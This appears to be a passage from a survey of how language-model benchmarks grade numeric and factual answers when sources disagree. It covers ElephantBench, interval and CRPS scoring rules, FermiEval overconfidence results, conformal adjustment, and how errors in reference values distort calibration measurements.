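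The reference ranges may contain errors too. Xie and colleagues illustrate incomplete derivation with BYD's gross profit per vehicle, for which the reference answer is 38,200 yuan and the range is 35,000 to 42,000. They say the right method is to multiply segment revenue of 602 billion yuan by a margin of 20.2% and divide by 4.27 million cars, but this gives about 28,500 yuan, which is outside the range. GPT-5.5 lost marks for using total revenue, 777 billion yuan, which reportedly put its answer 34% below the reference. With the published figures, its method gives about 36,800 yuan, which is inside the range. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but if it is in the benchmark, a model that does the calculation correctly loses marks. The team's final audit was supposed to check that such calculations were consistent.

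### ElephantBench: recalling both accounts

A benchmark can also store competing accounts separately instead of merging them into a range. ElephantBench, released in August 2026, does this for 1,094 questions, each with at least two accounts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Blind Men and the Elephant* to test what models recall without web search or documents.

The researchers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would discard from training data, because they wanted facts that few pages mention. A language model compared pages on related subjects and marked pairs that gave incompatible values for the same fact. A second model wrote two questions about each of 4,127 of these conflicts, one that named the subject and one that described it through clues. A web-search agent then looked for independent support for each value, and three of the researchers reviewed the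 results. About 13% of the questions remained after these checks.

The prompt asks models to state every value they recall if reputable sources differ, and to give only one value if they know only one. A judge model then grades the reply:

- *complete recall* (C): the reply contains all the stored accounts and nothing that contradicts them
- *partial recall* (P): it contains at least one account, but not all
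- *failed recall* (F): it contains none, or adds a wrong answer

The three rates add up to 100%. Pan and colleagues also report K = C / (C + P), the share of complete replies among those that recall at least one account without error. The table lists seven of the 32 models they tested.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% | 51.5% |
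| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 64.1% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22.5% | 53.0% | 24.5% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.4% | 24.3% | 74.3% | 5.3% |

A benchmark that accepts either account would hide much of the difference between these models. Kimi K3 would score 97.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.1%, even though they are 20 points apart on complete recall.

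Part of the explanation seems to be how often each account appears online. Pan and colleagues counted the pages in a public web corpus that supported each side of a conflict. With the page count for the more common account held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in (log-transformed) pages for the less common account was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete recall. More pages for the common account were mainly associated with more partial recall. This is only a correlation, and the corpus is a stand-in for training data that developers don't publish. If the explanation holds, a model may leave out an estimate because it was rare in the training data rather than because of any assessment of its quality.

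Letting models reason before answering raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In one case, the 4-billion-parameter version gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death when it answered directly, but after reasoning it gave only one and said that no reputable source disagreed.

### Are ElephantBench's accounts credible?

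A model should be expected to mention both accounts only if both are credible. One of the questions asks what birth date sources have reported for Mother Teresa, and the stored answers are 26 August 1910, from an IMDb biography, and 27 August 1910, from a website called Poem of Quotes. According to Pan and colleagues, the replies that got full credit typically explain that she was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th, which she regarded as her "true birthday". The second page therefore gave her baptism date as her birth date, which is a mistake by one source rather than a credible disagreement. Yet a model that correctly answers "26 August 1910" gets only partial credit. Of the 32 models, 18 got full credit, 13 got partial credit and one failed.

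A defender of the benchmark could point out that the question asks what sources have reported, and that the best reply mentions both dates. A user who has seen the 27th somewhere would find the explanation useful. But then complete recall partly measures whether a model knows about common errors, which is different from conveying real uncertainty.

Other items have the same problem. One released question in *Blind Men and the Elephant* asks which city reports give as Barack Obama's birthplace, and the stored answers are Honolulu and Mombasa. A model that answers only "Honolulu" therefore counts as recalling half of the answer, even though the Mombasa claim is a debunked conspiracy theory. Leo Tolstoy's birth date is stored as both 28 August and 9 September 1828, which are the same day in the Julian and Gregorian calendars. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an account with independent support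 may still reflect a source's error or misinformation.

They also had a model sort the conflicts by cause. Only 86 of the 1,094 questions, based on 30 conflicts, are about measurement or estimation, the category that would include excess deaths. Another 459 come from differences in scope or definition, and the rest are about timing or plain contradictions between reports. Averaged over all models, complete recall was highest for measurement and estimation, at 38.9%, and lowest for contradictory reports, at 18.0%. The headline scores are therefore weak evidence of how models handle disputed estimates, and probably understate how well they do.

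The nearest equivalent to the COVID-19 example is the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic. One question has the stored answers "50 million" and "upwards of 100 million", and 30 of the 32 models recalled both. But the release has at least ten questions about this death toll, with various pairs of answers. Two of them have almost the same wording, but one stores 20 million and 50 million while the other stores 30 to 40 million and 50 million. The reply "estimates range from 50 to 100 million" would be complete for one of the ten and partial for others. The accounts a model has to mention depend on which two web pages the researchers' software happened to pair.

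Finally, every ElephantBench question involves a conflict, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model invents disagreement about settled facts. A model that always added "but some sources differ" would not lose marks for it. Benchmarks that contain only settled questions have the opposite problem, and a mixture of both kinds of question would solve both problems.

### Other tests of conflicting sources

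An experiment in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often agents see a conflict and fail to report it, which DeepWeb-Bench's failure study doesn't show. The researchers planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks by changing a figure in some places but not others. Agents then had to read the documents and report any red flags. Agents working alone retrieved both figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%, about a third as often.

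Retrieving both figures more often did not necessarily lead agents to flag more conflicts. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading to other agents, they retrieved both figures in 68.7% of cases, but the final reports flagged only 13.2% of the conflicts. The agents that did the reading often left one of the two figures out of their summaries. When working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved both figures in 69.9% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 21.2%, yet each flagged 15.8% of the conflicts. The agents may have overlooked some of the conflicts, since Zhang and colleagues counted a figure as retrieved if it appeared anywhere in the text that the agent's tools returned. The planted conflicts were also errors in the documents, so the right response was to point them out, not to give a range.

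A grader can check whether an answer acknowledges disagreement without needing a reference range. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes instructions for a judge to first decide whether the sources conflict on the main claim, for instance because they give significantly different numbers. An answer that blends conflicting sources into one unqualified conclusion gets the verdict "conflict_missed". The verdict "consistent" requires that the sources agree and that the agent treated them as agreeing, so an agent that invents a disagreement shouldn't get it. This approach suits estimates of excess deaths well, because "WHO estimates 14.9 million and IHME 18.2 million" would avoid the "conflict_missed" verdict whatever the exact bounds of the reference range, but a vague "estimates vary" might avoid it too.

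Many tests of conflicting information still accept only one answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), which evaluates agents on conflicts that nobody can resolve, lists several earlier benchmarks that accept only one, including some that count the newest information as correct.

Another option is to compare the answer with several references one at a time. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) covers 18 problems from modelling contests and averages a model's score over all the available prize-winning papers for each problem. One problem asks whether momentum exists in tennis. Ten of the 11 papers conclude that it does, so a model that agrees with them scores 0.909 and one that disagrees scores 0.091. This is fairer than using one paper, especially since the paper previously used as the only reference was the one that disagreed with the rest. But averaging rewards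 siding with the majority, and a model gains nothing by explaining that the experts disagree.

GAUGE, which tests whether agents can build financial models of companies, is the benchmark that comes closest to using expert ranges as reference answers. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took models that different professional analysts had built for the same company and graded them against each other. The median score was 0.33 out of 1. Even with tolerances four times as wide, a third of the pairs scored below 0.70. Most other analysts would therefore fail a benchmark that used one analyst's model as the reference.

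For some of the quantities that depend on judgement, GAUGE accepts a range of values that professionals use. For the discount rate, which converts future profits into present value, the range extends 3.74 percentage points either side of one analyst's figure, but no further than the middle 80% of rates in the same industry. A value inside this range gets the top grade, and one slightly outside gets a lower passing grade. So although the range reflects disagreement among professionals, an answer can get full credit by giving a single number.

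Lu and colleagues also checked that their ranges were narrow enough to reject inaccurate values. They took real professional values for held-out companies and shifted them by multiples of the typical difference between two analysts of the same company. The industry ranges accepted 80.8% of the real values, but rejected 66.1% of those shifted by two typical differences and 85.4% of those shifted by three. DeepWeb-Bench could run a similar test on agents' answers to see whether its overlap rule rejects ranges that are much too wide.

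A limited search found no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 whose reference answers are ranges drawn from several official agencies. *NaijaFacts* (2026), which uses official statistics about Nigeria and has an extension to 54 countries, avoids conflicting figures by tying each indicator to a single source. It does this because the World Bank's total fertility rates differ from those in national reports of the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of household surveys.

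## Third view: ask for an interval and score it against one value

Under the third view, an evaluator asks the model to answer a factual question with an interval at a stated confidence level, such as 90%, and scores the interval against a single value treated as the truth. An evaluator can score an epidemiologist's range for next week's hospital admissions the same way, by waiting a week and comparing the range with the actual number.

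Scoring an interval against one value is attractive because a single formula can penalize both vagueness and false exactness in the same units. The containment rule gives a model no credit for saying how unsure it is, and DeepWeb-Bench's overlap rule can give full marks to "0% to 100%". With a well-chosen formula, intervals that are too narrow or too wide score worse on average, so a developer could train a model on the score without teaching it to overstate or understate its certainty. Grading is also simple arithmetic once the two bounds are known, which avoids the disagreements between judges that DeepWeb-Bench had on its range cells.

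A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a distribution F expects the best score by reporting F. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The 2007 journal version also gives a general family of proper rules for intervals. The simplest member is the interval score, which goes back to a 1972 article by the statistician Robert Winkler.

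### How the interval score works

Call the lower bound l, the upper bound u, the value used as truth y and the confidence level 1 − α. The interval score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

The first term is the interval's width. The other two are penalties for a true value y below or above the interval, and both are zero if the interval contains y. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, α is 0.1, so each unit of width adds 1 to the score and each unit by which the interval misses y adds 20. At 99%, each unit of a miss adds 200, because someone who claims to be nearly certain should rarely miss.

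The factor 2/α makes the rule proper. Let F(x) be the probability, in the forecaster's view, that the true value is at most x. Raising the lower bound slightly narrows the interval by that amount for certain. It also makes the miss larger by the same amount whenever the true value is below l, which happens with probability F(l). The same reasoning applies to the upper bound, so the derivatives of the expected score E are

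dE/dl = −1 + (2/α) × F(l)

dE/du = 1 − (2/α) × (1 − F(u)).

Setting the first derivatives to zero gives F(l) = α/2 and F(u) = 1 − α/2. The second derivatives are never negative, so this is a minimum. At 90% confidence, the best bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecaster's belief, which assigns a 5% chance to the truth falling below the interval and a 5% chance to it falling above.

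Suppose a model's probability distribution for excess deaths from the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 is a bell curve centered on 15 million, with a standard deviation of 1 million. The 90% interval that matches this distribution is 13.4 to 16.6 million. The table shows what this answer and four others would score at the 90% level, in millions of deaths.

| Answer | Score if the truth is 14.83 (WHO) | Score if the truth is 18.2 (IHME) | Score the model expects |
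|---|---|---|---|
| 15 exactly | 3.4 | 64.0 | 16.0 |
| 14 to 16 | 2.0 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| 13.4 to 16.6 | 3.2 | 35.2 | 4.1 |
| 12 to 18 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 0 to 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

The honest interval has the best expected score, but it doesn't score best on every question. If the truth is 14.83 million, the narrower "14 to 16 million" scores better, and the single value "15 million" scores almost as well as the honest interval. The advantage of honest reporting appears only in an average over many questions, so a benchmark with a few dozen items may well reward a model that overstates its precision and gets lucky.

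The interval score also penalizes a way of gaming coverage. A model could reach exactly 90% coverage by answering "zero to a trillion" to nine questions out of ten and giving an absurdly low range for the tenth. Those answers would be useless, and their interval score would be terrible.

A single score doesn't show why one model beats another, because a model can lose points for wide intervals or for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) therefore plot the width and the two penalties for misses separately in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. They compared two influenza models with similar average interval widths, and one did worse because its intervals missed more often.

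The argument about incentives applies only when a model or its developers optimize for the score. FermiEval, a test described below, prompts models for intervals without stating the scoring rule, so the rule can't influence their answers during the test. It would matter if developers trained a model on the score or used it to choose between versions.

### From one interval to a whole distribution

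A single interval says nothing about which values inside it are likelier. Forecasters who want more detail ask for several intervals at once. Teams that contribute to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects predictions of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, submit a median and 11 intervals at levels from 10% to 98%. As Bracher and colleagues explain, the hub grades them with the *weighted interval score*. If m is the median and S₁ to S_K are the interval scores at the K levels, it is

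WIS = (½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × Sₖ) / (K + ½).

With many evenly spaced levels, this approaches the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. The CRPS grades a complete distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 for values of x from y upwards and 0 below it. It measures how far the forecast is from a distribution that puts all its probability on the truth. For a point answer, it equals the ordinary absolute error, so the same scale can grade "14.9 million" and a full distribution.

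The CRPS penalises false exactness less than the 90% interval score does. In the example above, the model's expected CRPS is 0.56 million if it reports its whole belief and 0.80 million, about 1.4 times as much, if it answers "15 million". Under the interval score, the expected penalty for the bare number is almost four times that for the honest interval. Both rules favour honest reporting, so the choice between them depends on how badly the evaluator thinks an overconfident answer would hurt a user.

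Both rules also take into account how far off a forecast was. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, with means of 60 and 80, when the outcome turns out to be 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so the first forecast scores better because it is more spread out. The second scores better on the weighted interval score, with 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), according to a correction by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022). If the forecasts were for hospital beds, the second would have led to better preparation.

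Adding a tolerance to a proper scoring rule can make it improper. Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, credited forecasters with all the probability they had placed within a set distance of the outcome. The organizers wanted to reward accuracy that matters in practice, much as the accepted ranges in Google's SimpleQA Verified do. But the rule was improper because probability placed on one value earned credit for every outcome within that distance, so forecasters could gain by reporting a narrower distribution than they believed.

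### Large quantities can dominate the average

Interval scores are in the same units as the answer, so questions with large answers tend to have large scores. Suppose a benchmark asks for the five excess-death totals compared earlier, a model answers with WHO's intervals, and every interval contains the stored value. Each score is then the width of the interval. The table shows how much each question contributes to the total score, first with deaths as the unit and then after taking logarithms.

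| Question | Share of total score, in deaths | Share of total score, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| World | 50% | 16% |
| India | 47% | 48% |
| United States | 1% | 7% |
| Russia | 1% | 3% |
| Germany | 1% | 25% |

When the score is calculated in numbers of deaths, the world and India make up 97% of the total, and the model could double the width of its interval for Germany with almost no effect on that total. On the logarithmic scale, India still contributes a lot, but now because the uncertainty in its death toll is so large relative to the toll itself.

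*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends scoring on a logarithmic scale alongside the usual one. For answers close to the truth, an error in logarithms is roughly the relative error, so being 10% off counts about the same for Germany as for the world. The score stays proper. Logarithms preserve order, so the 5th percentile of the logged quantity is the logarithm of the 5th percentile, and the forecaster's best interval is the same on either scale. Dividing each score by the true value isn't proper, because it penalises errors more when the truth turns out to be small, so a forecaster can gain by reporting bounds lower than it believes.

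The choice of scale can change how models rank. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on a logarithmic scale, the ranking changed regardless of which dates, countries or outcomes they looked at. Compared with the original scale, the logarithmic scale penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing the downturn after a peak. Which ranking to prefer depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Bracher and colleagues defend the original scale because it gives most weight to the places and weeks with the most deaths, which matter most for public health. For a test of factual knowledge, weighting each question equally seems more natural, since the evaluator wants to know how a model handles uncertain numbers in general.

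Logarithms are undefined for zero and for negative estimates, such as the World Mortality Dataset's figure for Japan. Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every count to deal with zeros, but that wouldn't help with Japan's figure. An evaluator could ask for total deaths instead, which are always positive, or score such questions separately.

The problem of scale also arises in training. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced IntervalQA, a set of about 30,000 questions with numerical answers. Zou, Xiao and colleagues used it to train small language models to give intervals at confidence levels from 50% to 95%. They took logarithms of the answers before training, and designed their calibration measure to detect a model that is well calibrated for small numbers but not for large ones. Calibration error was 19.1 for the smallest model and 13.5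 for the largest.

### Changing the rule for human users

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, had a practical reason to look for alternatives. He was building an app that teaches people to state their confidence accurately, and users found the standard rules confusing. He recommends the ordinary interval score for answers of similar size, such as the year of an event in the 20th century, and the logarithmic version for answers that span orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States. But he lists several faults that they share:

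- One terrible answer can cost an unlimited number of points.
- A user who admits ignorance by giving an enormous interval gets an enormous penalty.
- An interval scores the same whether the truth is at its centre or its edge.

His own rules, "Distance" and "Order of magnitude", give up to 10 points for a narrow interval centred on the truth, and the score approaches zero as the interval becomes infinitely wide. A user can lose at most about 57 points on one question. The app also stretches each interval slightly before scoring it, so that a user still earns some points when the true value is on the boundary.

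These rules aren't proper, as Greenberg acknowledges. For example, the cap on losses means that once an answer is bad enough, being even further off doesn't lower the score, which reduces the penalty for reckless guesses. He accepts this because a learner has to understand the feedback within seconds. That reason doesn't apply to a benchmark, since a bad score won't discourage a language model. His first complaint does apply, because a few answers that are far off can determine a model's average score. Reporting the median score, or reporting coverage and average width separately, would reveal this without changing the rule.

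### FermiEval: 99% intervals that contain the truth 65% of the time

Language models do badly when asked for high-confidence intervals. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The questions come from Science Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each answer is stored as an exponent of ten, so the answer to the pennies question is 13, meaning 10¹³. The set has 500 test questions and 500 training questions.

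Epstein and colleagues prompted three small commercial models for two whole numbers, L and U, such that the interval from 10^L to 10^U had a given chance of containing the answer. They set that chance at levels from 90% to 99.8%. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, which is named Grok-3-mini in the paper's text and Grok-4-fast in its table of scores. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the stored answer only about 65% of the time.

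Asking GPT-4o-mini for more confidence hardly changed how often its intervals contained the answer, which was 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The misses were also large. Its average score at the 99% level was 237.57, where each power of ten outside the interval adds 200 points. Since it missed about 36% of the answers, this implies an average miss of roughly three powers of ten, though a few extreme cases may account for much of that.

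Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model perceives only a random slice of its own distribution each time it answers, and so misses the tails. This "perception tunnel" would explain why coverage stops rising as the requested confidence level increases, because the interval can't extend beyond the slice. But they proposed the theory to explain that pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence for it. A better test would be to ask the model the same question many times and check whether the spread of the bounds recovers the missing tails, as their theorem predicts.

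Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o-mini has more information about its uncertainty than its stated intervals convey. The researchers also read the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible whole-number answer, and took the most likely numbers until their probabilities added up to the required total. This raised coverage from 63% to 85% at the 90% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. It improved the interval score at 99%, from 237.57 to 191.03, but made it worse at 90%, from 27.92 to 33.32. Judged by coverage alone, both changes would be improvements, but the interval score also penalizes width.

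FermiEval's coarse answers help when a quantity is disputed. WHO's and IHME's estimates of the pandemic's death toll both round to 10⁷, the nearest power of ten, so a grader doesn't have to choose between them. But answers this coarse can't show whether a model knows the range that someone asking about the pandemic would want.

### Conformal adjustment

If a model's intervals are reliably too narrow, an evaluator can measure by how much and widen them. Epstein and colleagues used a standard statistical method called *conformal prediction*, which works as follows:

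1. Collect the model's intervals for n questions with known answers that are not part of the test.
2. For each question, calculate how far the true value lies outside the interval, as the larger of L − y and y − U. The result is negative if the interval contains the true value.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 500 questions and a 90% target, this is the 451st.
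4. Add that distance to both ends of every new interval.

For example, if the 451st distance is two powers of ten, every interval widens by two powers of ten on each side. If it is negative, the intervals shrink. The adjusted intervals contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average if the new questions are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning roughly that both come from the same pool. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model produced its intervals.

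On FermiEval, this brought coverage close to the requested levels. At the 99% level, the interval score averaged over the three models fell by 59.4%. The abstract reports a 54% fall, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone (from 237.57 to 108.98). At the 90% level, the average fall was about 25%.

The method corrects how often the intervals contain the true value on average, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to identify the questions it is likely to get wrong. Every interval gets the same extra margin, so intervals for easy questions become needlessly wide, and those for the hardest questions may still be too narrow. The requirement that questions be exchangeable is also hard to meet. An evaluator who calibrated a model on well-documented figures, such as populations and mountain heights, would have no guarantee of coverage for questions about excess deaths. Chatbot users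 get the unadjusted interval, so a benchmark should report the unadjusted score as well.

### Models barely respond to the requested confidence

Flat coverage also appears outside FermiEval. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini about 7,000 questions on finance, medicine and general knowledge, and asked for intervals at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The table compares the results for GPT-4o-mini, answering without step-by-step reasoning, with those from FermiEval.

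| Requested confidence | General knowledge | Medicine | Finance | FermiEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 60% | 17% | not tested |
| 80% | 68% | 61% | 18% | not tested |
| 90% | 68% | 60% | 19% | 63% |
| 95% | 67% | 60% | 21% | 59% |
| 99% | not tested | not tested | not tested | 64% |

Coverage depends on the subject and hardly at all on the requested confidence level. At the 60% level, the general-knowledge intervals are wide enough or even too wide, and the medical ones are about right. At the 95% level, both are too narrow, because the models seem to give much the same interval whatever level the prompt requests. The table therefore only partly supports Bahaj and colleagues' conclusion that the models are overprecise across the board.

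Bahaj and colleagues also report that the length of the intervals has almost no correlation with the requested level. This is weak evidence by itself because the finance answers run from about −2 billion to 81 billion, and differences in size between questions could hide a tendency to widen intervals at higher confidence. The flat coverage is more convincing. The very low finance results may have another cause, since the prompt had a place for the question but apparently none for the company report it was about. Even so, a model without that report should give a very wide interval.

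Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on general knowledge from 68% to 80%, but made little difference for GPT-3.5-turbo. Asking GPT-4o-mini to review several of its own intervals and propose a better one lowered coverage to 59%. Taking the lowest and highest bounds from three answers raised it to 76%, mainly because the combined interval was wider.

### Five data points' worth of knowledge

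A test of calibration should contain questions that models can estimate but haven't memorized. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas created such questions by filtering three real datasets by randomly chosen conditions. One question might ask for the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. Probably no one has published that number, but a model that knows about each condition can make a reasonable guess. The benchmark has 178 such statistics, with 74 from a US health survey, 61 on company finance and 43 on jobs and pay.

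Models answer with a complete probability distribution, and Renda and colleagues divide its CRPS by that of a simple statistical estimate based on five randomly chosen records. A ratio below 1 means the model did better than the five-record estimate.

| Model | Company finance | Health | Jobs and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
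| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

Only one of these results beats the baseline, and it does so narrowly. Comparing against the baseline makes a score easier to interpret than CRPS alone, because the score can be described in terms such as "as good as looking up five patients". It also lets an evaluator compare subjects with different units.

The ratio only partly solves the problem of scale. According to the published formulas, Renda and colleagues average the errors within each subject before dividing, so statistics with large values still count for more. On the health statistics, o4-mini's central estimate was closer than the five-record estimate 74% of the time, but its average CRPS was 17% worse, possibly because of large errors on a few questions. Its distributions were still useful as a starting point. When the researchers updated them with five real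 records, the result was better than the same update starting from an uninformative distribution about 70% of the time in each subject.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

The tests so far fix the confidence level and let the model choose the width. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reversed this in a test called LifeEval. They told a model someone's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A life table from the US Social Security Administration gives the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the subject.

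Averaged over 11 models, stated confidence at a radius of one year was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose with the radius, but by less than the probability did. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern across six sets of questions, most of them true-or-false or multiple-choice. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science questions.

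*Beyond Confidence* (2026) also reports a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones for all 12 models it covers. The gap rose from 11 to 37 percentage points for the GPT model. The Claude model was slightly underconfident on standard tasks and overconfident by 20 points on hard ones. Disputed quantities are among the hardest to estimate, so a model that looks well calibrated on a mixture of questions may still be badly overconfident on them.

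Models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval. The five in the study averaged 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% chance of being right, while the six others averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. The correlation between confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. GPT-4o-mini's flat intervals are therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do. But LifeEval is an unusually favourable case, because a model may have memorised the life table and can calculate the probability from it. The researchers also discarded 54 answers hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them.

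Few interval results exist for the models of 2026. In one small test that year, six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, estimated how many species belong to various groups of birds. The models gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval with a central estimate. Taxonomists regularly split and merge bird species, so some of the counts are disputed. Opus 4.8 had the best CRPS overall and did best on the most disputed groups, while Sonnet 5 did best on the undisputed ones. This is weak evidence, because each model answered only 54 questions and the tester estimated that separating those two models reliably would take more than 3,000.

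The bird test also included a check that needs no reference answer. A model's estimates are inconsistent if its estimate for a genus is higher than its estimate for the family that contains it. Only two answers failed this check, both from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A similar check would work for excess deaths, since a model's estimates for separate countries shouldn't add up to far more than its estimate for the world. These checks can reveal inconsistent answers, but passing them doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

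### One value has to stand as truth

Each of these tests needs a single value to treat as the truth when scoring. For the number of bird species, that value came from one checklist, the IOC World Bird List, although other authorities give different counts. FermiEval uses 10¹¹ pounds as the weight of all the ants on Earth, which nobody has measured directly. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that OpenEstimate's values come from finite samples and carry some error. LifeEval relies on a table that applies 2022 death rates to a whole lifetime, so a model that predicts longer lives because of future medical improvements would lose points.

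These simplifications do little harm when the error in the stored value is small compared with the models' intervals, but for excess deaths it isn't. In the example above, the honest interval of 13.4 to 16.6 million scores 3.2 if the benchmark stores WHO's central estimate and 35.2 if it stores IHME's.

The two bodies' own intervals would do no better. At the 95% level, where each million by which an interval misses adds 40 to the score, WHO's interval scores 68 against IHME's central estimate, and IHME's scores 93 against WHO's. An answer of "0 to 60 million" would score 60 in both cases, better than either. WHO's interval deserves its bad score if IHME is right, and IHME's deserves its bad score if WHO is right. In forecasting, the outcome can settle such a dispute, but no outcome will ever settle it for excess deaths, so the result depends on which body the evaluator chose.

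## Fourth view: treat the reference as an uncertain measurement

WHO thinks its central estimate of excess deaths could be off by more than a million. Under the fourth view, a benchmark's grader takes this possible error into account when it compares answers with the estimate, instead of treating the estimate as the truth.

The main argument for this view is that other fields have long had the same problem and have worked out how to handle it. Meteorologists check their forecasts against instruments that have their own errors. At a workshop of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2007), they were already comparing two remedies: adding the observation error to the forecast and removing it from the observation. Testing laboratories check each other's results even though none of them knows the exact amount of lead in a water sample. Both fields' methods work for any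 numerical answer, and the information they require is often available because many reference bodies publish an interval with their estimate.

No correction is needed when the reference is much more accurate than the answers. *Measuring the performance of sensors that report uncertainty* (Martin, Molteno and Parry, 2014) compares 14 methods for estimating a cow's weight as it walks over a weighbridge. It scores each method's 90% intervals against the weight of the same cow standing still, and treats that weight as exact because its error is much smaller. Excess deaths have no reference that is so much more accurate than the estimates being scored.

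### A calibrated model can look overprecise

Suppose a model's prediction for a quantity is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that over many such questions, the true values are spread around the model's central estimates in exactly this way.

1. The model's 90% interval extends 1.645 either side of its central estimate, so it contains the truth 90% of the time.
2. The reference is the truth plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
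3. The gap between the central estimate and the reference combines both errors. Variances of independent errors add up, so the gap has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414.
4. The interval's half-width of 1.645 is therefore only 1.163 standard deviations of the gap.
5. A bell curve has 75.5% of its probability within 1.163 standard deviations of the centre, so the interval contains the reference about 75.5% of the time.

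A grader who treats the reference as the truth will conclude that the model's intervals are far too narrow, even though they are exactly right. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data, in which a perfect forecast looks too narrow when the data used to check it contain errors.

If r is the standard deviation of the reference error divided by that of the model's belief, and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, then

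coverage = 2Φ(1.645 / √(1 + r²)) − 1.

| Reference error relative to the model's uncertainty (r) | Coverage of a correct 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 85.9% |
| 1 | 75.5% |
| 2 | 53.8% |

Small errors in the reference hardly matter. ISO 13528, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for comparing laboratories (ISO, 2015), suggests adjusting the scores when the uncertainty of the reference is more than 0.3 times the spread that the organizers allow between laboratories.

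Reference error is large enough to matter for excess deaths. WHO's 95% interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.85 million. If that is right, and a model's justified belief has a standard deviation of 1 million, the model's 90% interval would contain WHO's central estimate only 79% of the time. But reference error is unlikely to explain results as bad as FermiEval's, where 99% intervals contained the stored answer 65% of the time. For a calibrated model to score that badly, the errors in the stored answers would have to be about 2.6 times as large as the model's uncertainty.

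If a developer trained a model until its 90% intervals contained the reference 90% of the time, the intervals would be too wide. With r = 1, they would be 41% wider than intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time, and they would contain the truth 98% of the time.

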